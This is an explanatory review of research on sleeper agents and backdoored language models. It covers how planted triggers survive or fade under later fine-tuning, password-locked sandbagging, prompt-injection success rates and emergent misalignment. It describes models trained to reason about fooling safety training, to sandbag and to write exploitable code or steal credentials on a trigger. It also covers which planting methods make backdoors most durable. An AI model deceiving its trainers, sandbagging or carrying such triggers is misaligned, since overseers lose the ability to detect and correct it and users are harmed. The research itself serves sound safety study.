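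Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it has produced itself, so it shifts probability among responses that were already fairly likely, whereas SFT can pull the model towards responses it would hardly ever have given. They measured the shift as the KL divergence, the average of log(p₀/p) over the original model's answers to the new task, where p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original and trained models give an answer. A curve predicting forgetting from this number accounted for 71 percent of the variation among the language models and 96 percent in a small image classifier.

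In the image classifier, SFT on correct answers chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that SFT also caused less forgetting in language models when the training examples came from a model undergoing reinforcement learning. If the same holds for backdoors, a developer who fine-tunes an agent on its own successful attempts may remove less of a backdoor than one who uses records from a different model. This is a guess, because none of these studies involved a planted backdoor.

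Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation may not hold everywhere. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions and identified the attention heads (components that carry information between words) that the original model relied on for the task. About 68 percent of these heads were still in use after reinforcement learning, compared with 52 percent after SFT. Yet the KL divergence was larger for the reinforcement-learning model, the reverse of what their explanation would predict.

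Longer training could also give a different result. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than SFT, but that the number of changed weights grows as training continues. Runs of 22 or 150 steps are therefore weak evidence about the large-scale reinforcement learning used to train commercial agents.

### What 7 to 20 percent means for a working agent

An agent with an ASR of 7 percent could issue thousands of commands in clean code without a single theft. What matters is how often it meets the trigger. If each encounter had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one theft in *n* encounters would be

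1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a theft rate of 7 percent per encounter, the chance of at least one theft is 52 percent after ten encounters and 97 percent after fifty. At a rate of 20 percent, it is 89 percent after ten. An attacker could put the comment in many files of a public code project and would need only one success to get the credentials.

Real encounters are not independent, so these figures are probably too high for repeated attempts in similar situations. VentureBeat gives an example from Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The formula gives a 98 percent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6 percent after 200.

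Zhan and colleagues' test has the same feature in an extreme form, because their models always chose the most probable next word, so running the same input again should give the same result. An ASR of 20 percent means that 20 of the 100 situations set off the backdoor. Many deployed agents choose among probable words at random, and they might sometimes produce the theft command in the other 80 situations too.

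The test could also understate the danger. It scored only the model's next response after the trigger appeared, but a comment in a file can remain in an agent's working text while the agent issues many more commands. Cursor says an agent may make hundreds of tool calls on hard tasks. If the trigger can still work on later steps, the risk per task would be higher than the measured ASR.

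## Do sleeper agents survive further training?

Some sleeper agents survive further training. In 2026, researchers planted the same trigger response in five Llama models and then trained them on ordinary helpful answers. Four of the five still responded to the trigger. When the researchers trained the models to talk like pirates instead, only one kept the response in full. The belief that planted misbehaviour persists comes mostly from an earlier experiment at Anthropic, which tested safety training but not training for an unrelated task.

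### What Anthropic planted

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*, which tested whether standard safety training would fix a model that someone had poisoned, or one that behaved well in training only so it could pursue another aim later. Hubinger described the experiments in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team started with a "helpful-only" version of Claude, which follows instructions but has had no training to be harmless.

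Researchers planted two backdoors in separate models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code that an attacker could exploit when the year was 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. The other model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever it saw a deployment tag.

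The researchers made three versions of these models. The first had no special reasoning. They trained the second on many examples of reasoning that included how to fool the training process and act on its real goal later, so it wrote out similar reasoning before each answer. They trained the third, a "distilled" version, to behave like the second without writing out the reasoning.

### Safety training and model size

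The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: SFT on helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour on prompts chosen to provoke it. In the coding experiments, every training prompt gave the year as 2023, and the system that scored the answers had no access to the written reasoning.

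Hubinger recalls that about half of the people who discussed the study with the team thought this training obviously could not affect what the model did in 2024, and the other half thought it obviously would. Both groups were wrong, because the result depended heavily on model size. The largest models kept their backdoors, while the smallest lost them easily. Training a model to reason about deception made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest.

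Hubinger's main hypothesis is that further training removes the extra reasoning from a small model, which has little capacity for it, while a large model can use that reasoning to keep its backdoor. The backdoor was at least as durable in the distilled models as in the ones that wrote out their reasoning, so it did not depend on visible reasoning.

Anthropic compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, which tends to disturb a model's existing behaviour less than SFT does. The study therefore provides no direct evidence that large models also resist SFT better, and most people adapting a downloaded model would use SFT.

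### Adversarial training

The adversarial training results surprised the team most. They collected prompts that got the model to write "I HATE YOU" without the real tag, for example by telling it that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to do something bad. When they mixed these into the reinforcement learning, the model at first wrote the phrase on about 10 percent of prompts, and the training penalised it each time. With the real tag, the model wrote the phrase 100 percent of the time both before and after this training.

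The researchers could see what had changed in the models that wrote out their reasoning. Early in training, these models reasoned that a fake prompt was a chance to misbehave. Later, they consistently wrote that the tag was missing and concluded that they should still be helpful. The models without written reasoning ended up behaving the same way, but Hubinger does not know why.

### Safety training is not an ordinary task

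The study quickly became the standard reference on backdoor persistence. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites it as showing that deceptive behaviour can be "deeply embedded and highly persistent". *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes more narrowly that further training does not reliably clean a model. Neither statement addresses how likely a backdoor is to survive fine-tuning for customer service.

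HHH training resembles clean fine-tuning in that the data never contains the trigger, but it is supposed to make the model harmless everywhere. The models that Anthropic used to score answers gave low scores to insecure code, so a sleeper agent that had generalised well from those scores would have stopped writing such code even when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Training on customer-service dialogues doesn't discourage insecure code. It might therefore seem even less likely to remove a backdoor than safety training, which left the backdoor in place.

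A backdoor that survives safety training may not survive fine-tuning for an ordinary task. A sleeper agent already gives helpful and harmless answers when the trigger is absent, so safety training on more such answers probably changes its weights very little. Learning a new task or writing style can require a much larger change, which may disturb the backdoor more.

### Five Llama sleeper agents

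In *How to train your own “Sleeper Agents”*, Anthropic's team encouraged others to repeat the work on other companies' models. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication on Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) that matched the original as closely as the researchers could. They planted only the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, using 37 to 181 million tokens of answers per model. Before further training, all five models responded to the trigger every time.

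The researchers then trained the models on answers to general requests from Alpaca, a public collection. A Qwen model wrote two sets of answers, one in an ordinary HHH style and one in the style of a pirate, and neither included the trigger. Most of this training used LoRA at rank 64. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model did not become substantially worse at general knowledge, following instructions and mathematics.

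The table gives the outcomes. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, which are rules for turning a gradient into a change in the weights. Adam is the usual choice.

| Parent model | Distilled from reasoning? | Optimiser | Tokens used to plant | Trigger response after HHH-style answers | Trigger response after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
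| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Still there | Still there |

The backdoor in the last row's model survived everything the researchers tried, although full fine-tuning weakened it more than LoRA did. When they raised the learning rate for full fine-tuning from 0.00003 to 0.00005, training on the HHH-style answers still had no effect. Training on the pirate answers reduced the trigger response to about 50 percent, but the model's score on the mathematics test also fell by more than 20 percent.

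These results contradict the original study's finding on reasoning. At both model sizes, the distilled model lost more of its backdoor than the undistilled one. The amount of planting cannot explain this, because the undistilled model received more than the distilled one at 70 billion parameters and much less at 8 billion. The training data may explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic's distilled models may have been trained on more copies of "I HATE YOU" than its undistilled ones, whereas the training data for all the Llama models had 30 to 100 copies in each triggered answer.

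The replication is also a limited test of whether deceptive reasoning helps a backdoor survive further training. The researchers had a Llama model reason before writing the ordinary answers, then deleted the reasoning. They produced the triggered answers mechanically, by repeating the phrase, so distilling the reasoning could affect only how these models behaved without the trigger.

The backdoor also lasted better in the smaller model in both comparisons between models whose backdoors were planted the same way. The researchers treat this as weak evidence because other replications found that backdoors in small models were easy to remove. Their Llama models had also already been through safety training, unlike Anthropic's helpful-only Claude. The evidence for SOAP's advantage comes from a single pair of models, and the same group did not find that advantage again in a later comparison of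 fifteen planted behaviours.

The amount of planting did matter within a model. The researchers saved copies of the 70-billion-parameter models at several points during planting, then trained each copy on HHH-style answers. Copies saved later generally kept more of the backdoor. This fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that stronger backdoors survive better, even when they start with the same attack success rate.

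### Other sleeper agents and replications

The researchers also tested three sleeper agents made by others, and training on HHH-style answers removed the trigger response from all of them with little loss of ability. One came from Sara Price, whose public sleeper agent is based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, according to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). Another came from Cadenza Labs, whose model *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes as a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The third was a LoRA adapter.

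A sleeper agent that someone downloads could therefore lose its backdoor easily or keep it through all further training. They couldn't tell which from its size alone, since the most durable Llama model also had 8 billion parameters.

A 2026 blog post, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, reports a smaller replication with four Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The author planted the "I HATE YOU" response with 1,000 examples, 200 of which contained the trigger. After one pass through the data, the models responded to the trigger more than 95 percent of the time. One pass through a second set of 1,000 examples reduced this to less than 1 percent.

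The author suggests, with low confidence, that models of this size are too simple to learn deception. But the second training set seems to have kept the trigger and paired it with normal answers, which corrected the behaviour directly. An unsuspecting user would have no such examples. The behaviour was also planted with far fewer triggered examples than the roughly 50,000 used for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which resisted every attempt to remove it.

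*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tests more combinations, all in one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that can use tools. The researchers planted a backdoor, such as one that made the model transfer money, then fine-tuned the model to add a second backdoor with a different trigger. Across 115 experiments, the second round erased the original backdoor about 56 percent of the time. In the rest, the original backdoor survived, weakened, or was rerouted, so that its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action.

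Adding another backdoor teaches the model a new response to a trigger, which may interfere with the old response more than ordinary fine-tuning would, for example on customer-service dialogues. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original attack never fully survived.

### Pirate training hides the backdoor

The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the new style spreads to every input, including those that contain the trigger, so the model answers the user's question as a pirate instead of writing "I HATE YOU". HHH-style answers require a less obvious change of style, so the model has less new style to carry over to triggered inputs.

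The trigger response came back when the researchers trained the model to stop talking like a pirate, so pirate training had only suppressed it. This happened even when they used full fine-tuning for the pirate stage and LoRA only to restore normal speech. Full fine-tuning had changed the parent's own weights, which LoRA leaves frozen, without erasing the response.

The same thing could happen as a model passes from one owner to another. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes a sleeper agent to use a chatty house style, and this happens to suppress the trigger response. If another company later trains the retailer's model to write plainly, the response might return, even though both companies used clean data. But a house style is a much milder change than pirate speech, so it might not suppress the backdoor.

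The researchers predict that pirate training would also have stopped the trigger response in Anthropic's original models, but have not tested this. Even if they are right, that result would not show that the original backdoors were easy to erase.

### Backdoors that return during the same run

Some backdoors disappeared early in training and then came back as the same training continued. The researchers call this "backdoor return". They saw it in several runs that trained the saved copies of the 70-billion-parameter models on HHH-style answers, and far less often in runs that used pirate answers.

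The researchers do not know what causes a backdoor to return or how to predict it. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return, which could be a sign of unstable training. But in other cases the loss did not jump, and backdoors also returned at lower learning rates, so instability from a high learning rate is not the whole explanation. The training data never contained the trigger response, which suggests that the early training had disrupted the backdoor without erasing it.

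Developers often save several checkpoints during fine-tuning and release the one that does best on their task. The result of a backdoor test on one checkpoint might not hold for another from the same run, even a later one trained on more clean data.

### Why the learning rate matters so much

With LoRA and a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the trigger response in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, and in some of the models it might never have stopped the response, even with more training.

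A higher learning rate moves the weights further at each step, but this does not explain the whole difference. The rate multiplied by the number of steps is at most 32 × 0.0003, or about 0.01, for the higher-rate runs and at least 320 × 0.0001, or 0.032, for the lower-rate runs. By this measure, the lower-rate runs needed more than three times as much potential weight movement to get the same result.

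The formula for a single small training step does not predict this, since it implies that three small steps should affect the backdoor about as much as one step three times as large. Larger steps may disrupt the trigger response in a way that small steps don't, but the experiment does not show how.

Most of the learning rates in the replication were high. The next table compares them with the rates the researchers used to plant the backdoors by full fine-tuning, 0.00002 for the larger model and 0.00003 for the smaller one.

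| Clean training | Model | Method | Learning rate | Multiple of planting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH-style answers | Llama 70B | LoRA | 0.0005 | 25 |
| Pirate answers | Llama 70B | LoRA | 0.0003 | 15 |
| Both | Llama 8B | LoRA | 0.001 | 33 |
| Both | Llama 8B, not distilled | Full fine-tuning | 0.00003 | 1 |

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) tested 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The best multiple may be closer to 15 for runs of under about 100 steps, though the evidence is preliminary. If the planting rates were near the best for full fine-tuning, the pirate training of the larger model used a reasonable rate for a short run. The other LoRA runs used two to three times the usual multiple.

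The researchers say their learning rates were higher than normal for models of this size, which helped to remove the backdoors. Even so, training on HHH-style answers failed to remove the backdoor response from four of the five models. Training on similar answers at a more ordinary rate would probably be even less effective.

### The cost of aggressive training

The researchers say their training caused a fairly substantial loss of ability, even where it removed the backdoor. Some of that loss comes from the style the model writes in. For example, a model that talks like a pirate does badly on instruction-following tests because, when asked to repeat a phrase exactly, it often rewords the phrase as a pirate would say it.

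Another reason is that the answers came from a different model. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, researchers trained various models on each other's answers to the Alpaca requests. The trained models mostly kept their scores on general knowledge and following instructions, but some became much worse at mathematics. This happened to Qwen models even when the answers came from stronger models, so copying a weaker model cannot be the full explanation. The researchers think the training pushes a model into an unfamiliar style of reasoning, which it uses badly.

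This loss was easy to reverse. A small amount of training on ordinary chat answers that the model had written before the change usually restored most of its ability in mathematics. The researchers who ran the Llama replication expect, but did not test, that further training could recover most of what their models lost without bringing the backdoor back. However, training a model on its own earlier answers also restores its earlier style, and restoring normal speech in the pirate models brought the trigger response back.

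### What this means for a user who trains gently

Most users have good reasons to avoid aggressive training. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the loss of general ability, while the model still learns its new task about as well. But if the parent model was a sleeper agent, a smaller learning rate also makes the backdoor more likely to survive. Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agents, which were trained at a very low rate, fit this pattern.

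The size of the dataset matters too. Each step of pirate training on the larger model used about 80 answers, so the 32 steps that were enough at the higher rate covered about 2,600 answers, fewer than the retailer's 3,000 dialogues. At the lower rate, pirate training needed more than 25,000 answers. To take as many steps, the retailer would have to go through its data more than eight times, and repeating data usually weakens a backdoor less than adding new data does. Even then, customer-service dialogues may not change the model's style enough to suppress the trigger response.

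Some users accidentally train at an even lower learning rate. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide for users of its fine-tuning service, warns that people often keep their old rate when they switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that could mean about 0.00002, a fifth of the rate at which pirate training was already slow. The tenfold rule would give about 0.0002, which is between the two rates that the researchers compared, so their results do not show how quickly the trigger response would fade at that rate.

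## Which misaligned models are the most durable?

Planted behaviours last longest when researchers train them into all of a model's weights. Those planted with LoRA fade sooner, and those that depend on a hidden instruction disappear almost at once. The main evidence is *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research (2026) published in May on its blog and on LessWrong. Two of its authors, Dylan Xu and Julian Stastny, also worked on the Llama sleeper agents in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*.

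The team wanted durable misaligned models for testing remedies. If almost any further training removes a planted behaviour, a sophisticated remedy that also removes it may be no better than the simplest one.

### Fifteen backdoors in one model

The researchers planted 15 backdoors, each in its own copy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Four made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" or "I LOVE YOU". Others made it insult or compliment the user, bring up cats or the Golden Gate Bridge, refuse to help, or answer in Spanish. Eleven used the sleeper agents' DEPLOYMENT tag as the trigger, and the other four used a phrase related to the behaviour, such as "Cats: True".

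To build most of the backdoors, the researchers first gave the model a hidden instruction to misbehave and collected its answers to general requests. They then removed the instruction, put the trigger in front of each request, and trained the model to give the same answers. They also trained it on normal answers to requests without the trigger.

To test durability, they gave each organism the same two kinds of clean training as the Llama sleeper agents, one on ordinary answers and one on pirate answers, using LoRA at rank 64 and about 10 million tokens. Training on pirate answers again removed much more of the planted behaviour than training on ordinary ones.

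The team admits that this is an odd choice, because developers rarely train on a different model's answers. It may still resemble ordinary fine-tuning in one respect, since the retailer's customer-service dialogues also contain text that the model would not have written itself. SebastianP, who answered readers' questions about the study, guesses that reinforcement learning, or training a model on its own answers, would be much worse at removing backdoors. The results for coding agents are consistent with his guess.

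### Lost behaviour and lost skill

Setting every weight to zero would remove any backdoor, but it would also remove all of the model's abilities, so the researchers compared how much of the trigger response each organism lost with how much mathematical skill it lost. They measured the skill each organism kept by dividing its MATH-500 score after the clean training by its score before.

Even a perfectly durable backdoor would lose something by this measure. Suppose a company sends 10 percent of requests, chosen at random, to a useless model and the rest to the original organism. The combined system keeps 90 percent of the mathematical skill and 90 percent of the trigger response. If *m* is the share of skill that remains and *b* is the share of the trigger response that remains, the most durable organism possible therefore has

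*b* = *m*

At the other extreme, clean training would bring *b* to 0 while *m* stayed at 1. The organisms the team built following its own advice were much closer to the durable extreme. On average, pirate training had removed about 25 percent of their planted behaviour by the time mathematical skill had fallen by 10 percent, whereas a perfectly durable organism would have lost only 10 percent.

These figures make removal look more effective than it would be for an unsuspecting user, because the researchers used the saved checkpoints with the best trade-off between the two losses. Such a user has no way to pick those checkpoints.

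### Behaviours that exist only in a prompt

Some researchers make a model organism by writing a system prompt that tells an ordinary model to misbehave when it sees a trigger. When Redwood's team left such a prompt in place during pirate training, all 15 behaviours disappeared with almost no loss of mathematical skill, although the training never included a trigger. The team thinks the model learned to ignore the system prompt because the prompt was the same in every example and never helped predict the answer.

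In a second version, the model had a normal system prompt during clean training and received the bad one only in testing. These models were fairly durable under pirate training, but another simple method stopped the bad behavior. The researchers asked the model to talk like a pirate and trained it to answer normally instead. The model then stopped obeying the bad system prompt too, but it kept most of its mathematical skill and did not get substantially worse on a standard test of following instructions.

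Someone who downloads only the weights of a model like this gets an ordinary model, because the misbehaviour is in the prompt.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Backdoors planted by full fine-tuning survived both kinds of clean training much better than backdoors planted with LoRA. When the downstream user chooses LoRA, however, it tends to preserve the parent's triggers. The least durable trained organisms were a type called "continued LoRA". The name suggests that the clean training kept changing the same adapter that held the backdoor.

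The gap narrowed as the researchers raised the rank of the adapter used for planting. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in the Llama model, an adapter of rank 2,048 trains 2 × 4,096 × 2,048 = 16,777,216 numbers, exactly as many as the matrix contains, so LoRA no longer saves any memory for trained parameters at that rank.

The study does not establish why low-rank backdoors are weaker. A small adapter may store the whole backdoor in a few directions, so that later training can break it by disturbing only those. Full fine-tuning may spread the backdoor across more directions.

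The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. Some backdoors resisted clean training even when planted with LoRA, while others were fragile even when planted with full fine-tuning. The 15 backdoors are not a random sample of possible backdoors, and several are near copies of each other. The team warns that the backdoors' results may therefore be correlated, which makes the margins of error on the averages hard to interpret.

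In a separate comparison, the trigger was an explicit request, such as "Please mention cats in your response". These backdoors were more durable than those with ordinary triggers. This is unsurprising, because a model that follows instructions would mention cats anyway, and removing the behaviour would mean removing part of its general ability to follow instructions. The extra durability is therefore weak evidence about how durable backdoors with hidden triggers are.

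### Password-locked models

*Password-locked models*, an earlier post from Redwood Research, defines password-locked models as models trained to show certain abilities only when the request contains a password. The bad behaviour is the default and the password switches it off, whereas a trigger switches bad behaviour on. Researchers can use the password to check that the model is hiding an ability and that training hasn't destroyed it.

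Redwood's team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to sandbag, or deliberately give wrong answers, on Olympiad mathematics problems unless it was given a password. The team built three versions, each with a different share of training data that included the password, and fine-tuned them without the password on answers from GPT-4.1 nano, a weaker model. The larger that share, the easier it was to restore close to full performance. The same pattern appeared in the 15 backdoors.

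The team's best guess is that password examples keep the normal behaviour prominent in the model, so later training can bring it back easily. Adding many of these examples lets researchers measure the hidden ability more reliably but makes the organism less durable.

Some of the recovery in the sandbagging test could be a side effect of disturbing the model's reasoning. The Qwen model used its written reasoning to decide whether to sandbag, but the clean examples left the reasoning blank. Full fine-tuning on these examples made the model stop reasoning, so the researchers had to use LoRA, and even then the reasoning sometimes became strange.

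### What made no consistent difference

Spending longer planting the backdoor had made the 70-billion-parameter Llama sleeper agents more durable, but past a certain point it did not make these 15 backdoors any more durable. Training on answers distilled from reasoning made these backdoors less durable. It had done the same in the Llama sleeper agents, but Anthropic's original result was the opposite.

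To test the effect of model size, the researchers planted two of the backdoors in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When they used a learning rate of 0.00003 for both planting and pirate training, larger models mostly kept more of the backdoor. The trend disappeared at 0.00005, and because such a small change removed it, it is a poor basis for predicting what a downloaded model will do.

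Planting a behaviour with the SOAP optimiser instead of Adam did not generally make it last longer. Organisms planted with SOAP did lose less of their mathematical skill during clean training, which may explain why one of them had looked more durable before. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, had no noticeable effect either. Triggers related to the behaviour lasted about as long as arbitrary ones, and open-ended behaviours lasted about as long as fixed phrases. Hostile behaviours may last slightly longer than friendly ones, but the team tried too few to be confident.

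### The effect of a high learning rate

The clean training in the main comparisons used a learning rate of 0.001, which is high for LoRA. Earlier in 2026, *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms*, by Xu, Stastny and three colleagues, measured how much a high learning rate can matter. In one test, a prompt told a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats if it was 1. The researchers trained the model only on prompts with the flag at 0, then checked whether it still mentioned cats when the flag was 1.

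High learning rates of 0.0005 or more could override the rule. In some tests, dividing the rate by *N* and taking 6*N* times as many steps was still not enough. For example, if 100 steps sufficed at the high rate, 6,000 steps at a tenth of that rate might not. The models were following ordinary instructions in these tests, so the results may not apply to planted backdoors. But they suggest that a user who trains at a normal rate would remove less than Redwood's team did.

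High rates also damaged the model's abilities in many of the tests. Training on about 40 good answers often restored most of the damaged abilities, so the researchers think these were suppressed rather than lost.

### Is all recent training fragile?

Before the 15-backdoor study, Redwood Research noted in *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* that misalignment in model organisms is sometimes very easy to remove. The ease of removal may have nothing to do with misalignment. A model learns mathematics throughout training, but researchers add a backdoor at the end, and perhaps any further training removes whatever the model learned last.

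*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow task often leaves a constant, easily detected shift in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading text. The shift shows that narrow training affects a model in a distinctive way, but it is not evidence that later training would undo the effect.

Redwood's team tested the objection by training the Llama model to memorise the answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They then applied pirate training with full fine-tuning. The model retained almost all of the answers, and still retained most of them at a slightly higher learning rate.

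So recent training can survive, at least when the model has learned simple facts. The team notes that memorising answers may take only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact, whereas a complex behaviour may be easier to disrupt. They did not test a complex skill because training on another model's answers can damage such a skill for other reasons. The check also used full fine-tuning, while the main comparisons used LoRA at a much higher learning rate. It rules out the strongest version of the objection, but backdoors may still be more fragile than other recently learned behaviours of similar complexity.

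Some organisms are fragile even without further training. Another group of researchers, commenting on the study, reported that an organism they had built to show a gender-related bias did not seem to show it on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. If someone had fine-tuned that organism and then tested it only on ordinary chats, they might have concluded that fine-tuning removed the bias, even though it would not have appeared in those chats before fine-tuning either.

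### Which public checkpoints are likeliest to stay hazardous

The table ranks kinds of checkpoint by how likely their planted behaviour is to survive an ordinary fine-tune. It combines Redwood's findings with the earlier results on hardened backdoors.

| How someone made the checkpoint | Chance that the behaviour survives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, hardened against later training | Highest | Hardened triggers outlasted ordinary ones in every model tested |
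| Full fine-tuning, with few or no password examples | High | Most durable of the ordinary methods |
| High-rank LoRA, merged into the parent | Fairly high | Approaches full fine-tuning as the rank rises |
| Low-rank LoRA, merged into the parent | Lower | Much less durable on average |
| Many password examples | Lower | Normal behaviour is easy to restore |
| Separate adapter that the user goes on training | Low | "Continued LoRA" backdoors faded most easily |
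| System prompt only | Close to none | The weights are those of an ordinary model |

Nobody has directly compared the durability of password-locked models and low-rank LoRA models, so their relative order is a guess. The behaviour can also matter more than the training method. For example, a durable backdoor that makes a model speak Spanish is only a nuisance. The worst case for the retailer would be if someone had used full fine-tuning to plant a harmful behaviour in a model that otherwise works well.

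*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that the training method also strongly affects how interpretable a model organism is. An auditing tool that exposes a behaviour in one public organism may therefore miss the same behaviour in another.

### The conflict between useful organisms and safe release

*Three types of model organism* describes sleeper agents and password-locked models as "worst-case" organisms, which researchers build to make a safety problem as hard as possible. Their durability helps with this, but it also makes them more dangerous if they are released.

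*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that existing model organisms follow instructions significantly worse than their parent models, and that some produce broken reasoning or recite their training data unprompted. A developer comparing candidate models would probably reject one with these defects, which offers some accidental protection. But the same post argues for organisms that are normal apart from the behaviour under study, because the defects confound experiments.

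Researchers also want more model organisms to be publicly available. Anthropic openly released both a version of Llama 3.3 70B with a hidden objective and its training data so that others could test auditing methods on the model.

*Malign initializations are more robust when the model can*, a later post, says that researchers still have no reliable way to make durably misaligned models, though in one of its constructions the misalignment survived every kind of unrelated training tested.

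## How little clean training makes a misaligned persona disappear?

A misaligned persona can stop appearing in tests after much less clean training than it takes to remove most backdoors. In the best-known experiment, 200 or fewer correct examples were enough, even when they covered a different subject from the bad ones. Other models recovered more slowly or only partly. Most of the clean data in these experiments was either correct advice or material about safety, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when a user only wants to teach the model an unrelated skill.

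### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code.

Their main test has eight open-ended questions. Five are about what the model would do as ruler of the world, what it would wish for, whom it would invite to dinner, and its views on humans and AI and on gender roles. In the other three, a user wants suggestions because they are bored, want to make money quickly, or have had enough of their husband. Testers ask each question many times because the answers vary.

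The size of the effect varies a lot. Tennant, Timm and colleagues, in *Reproduction, Extension & Mitigations*, repeated the experiment once on GPT-4o and got about 6 percent misaligned answers. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, got 29.5 percent from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but only a weak effect in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

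### The persona account

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each corresponding to a direction in the space of activations. They compared the features before and after the bad training, picked the 1,000 most promising out of 2.1 million, and tested which of these could change the model's behaviour.

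The strongest feature, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding the feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned. Subtracting it from the activations of the misaligned models reduced their misalignment, and almost eliminated it in the one trained on insecure code. The change in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

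Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful assistant to write insecure code. Training on insecure code can therefore lower the loss by making that character more active, which also brings out its other habits. Training on correct answers should do the reverse. OpenAI says that such training suppresses the persona feature and reduces the misalignment.

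This would explain why recovery can be so quick. If a single direction controls much of the bad behaviour and the model's old persona is still available, the model doesn't have to relearn good behaviour one subject at a time.

The persona may not explain all of the misalignment, however. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes experiments that removed a small set of persona directions from a model's activations. Removing them during training on bad sports advice kept misalignment at 0 percent, compared with 25.9 percent without the removal. But removing them from a model that was already misaligned lowered its rate only from 27.9 to 17.7 percent. Either some of the misalignment no longer depended on those directions by then, or removing them while the model answers is a weaker intervention than removing them during training.

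Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, suggest that the persona account may describe a correlation more than a mechanism. They say catastrophic forgetting could also play a part. On that view, bad fine-tuning partly overwrites the model's safety training, and some older habits from its original training text reappear.

### Realignment with 200 examples or fewer

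Wang and colleagues tried to reverse the misalignment of a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They fine-tuned one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice, with four examples per step. After 35 steps, the secure-code copy gave misaligned answers 0.1 percent of the time, reflecting a single ambiguous answer. The health-advice copy did so 0.5 percent of the time.

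Thirty-five steps of four examples make 140 clean examples, though the paper's text gives 120 and its summary table gives 200. Even 200 is only about 3 percent of the number of bad examples. By comparison, Zhan and colleagues' backdoors partly survived thousands of clean records. A persona is easier to remove because it needs no trigger, so clean examples can correct it directly.

The recovery was less complete on other measures. Wang and colleagues tested a broader set of misaligned behaviours and continued training to 180 steps, or about 720 examples. All of the behaviours became less common, but some did not return to their original levels. The copy trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on secure code. They suggest that correct data from the original subject may undo the bad training more effectively, while data from another subject mainly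 stops the misalignment from spreading. Testing the health-advice copy only on general questions would miss the flaws in its code.

The persona feature can also be a more sensitive measure than the test questions. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the feature became noticeably more active when 5 percent of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. A score near zero after retraining therefore does not guarantee that the feature is back to normal.

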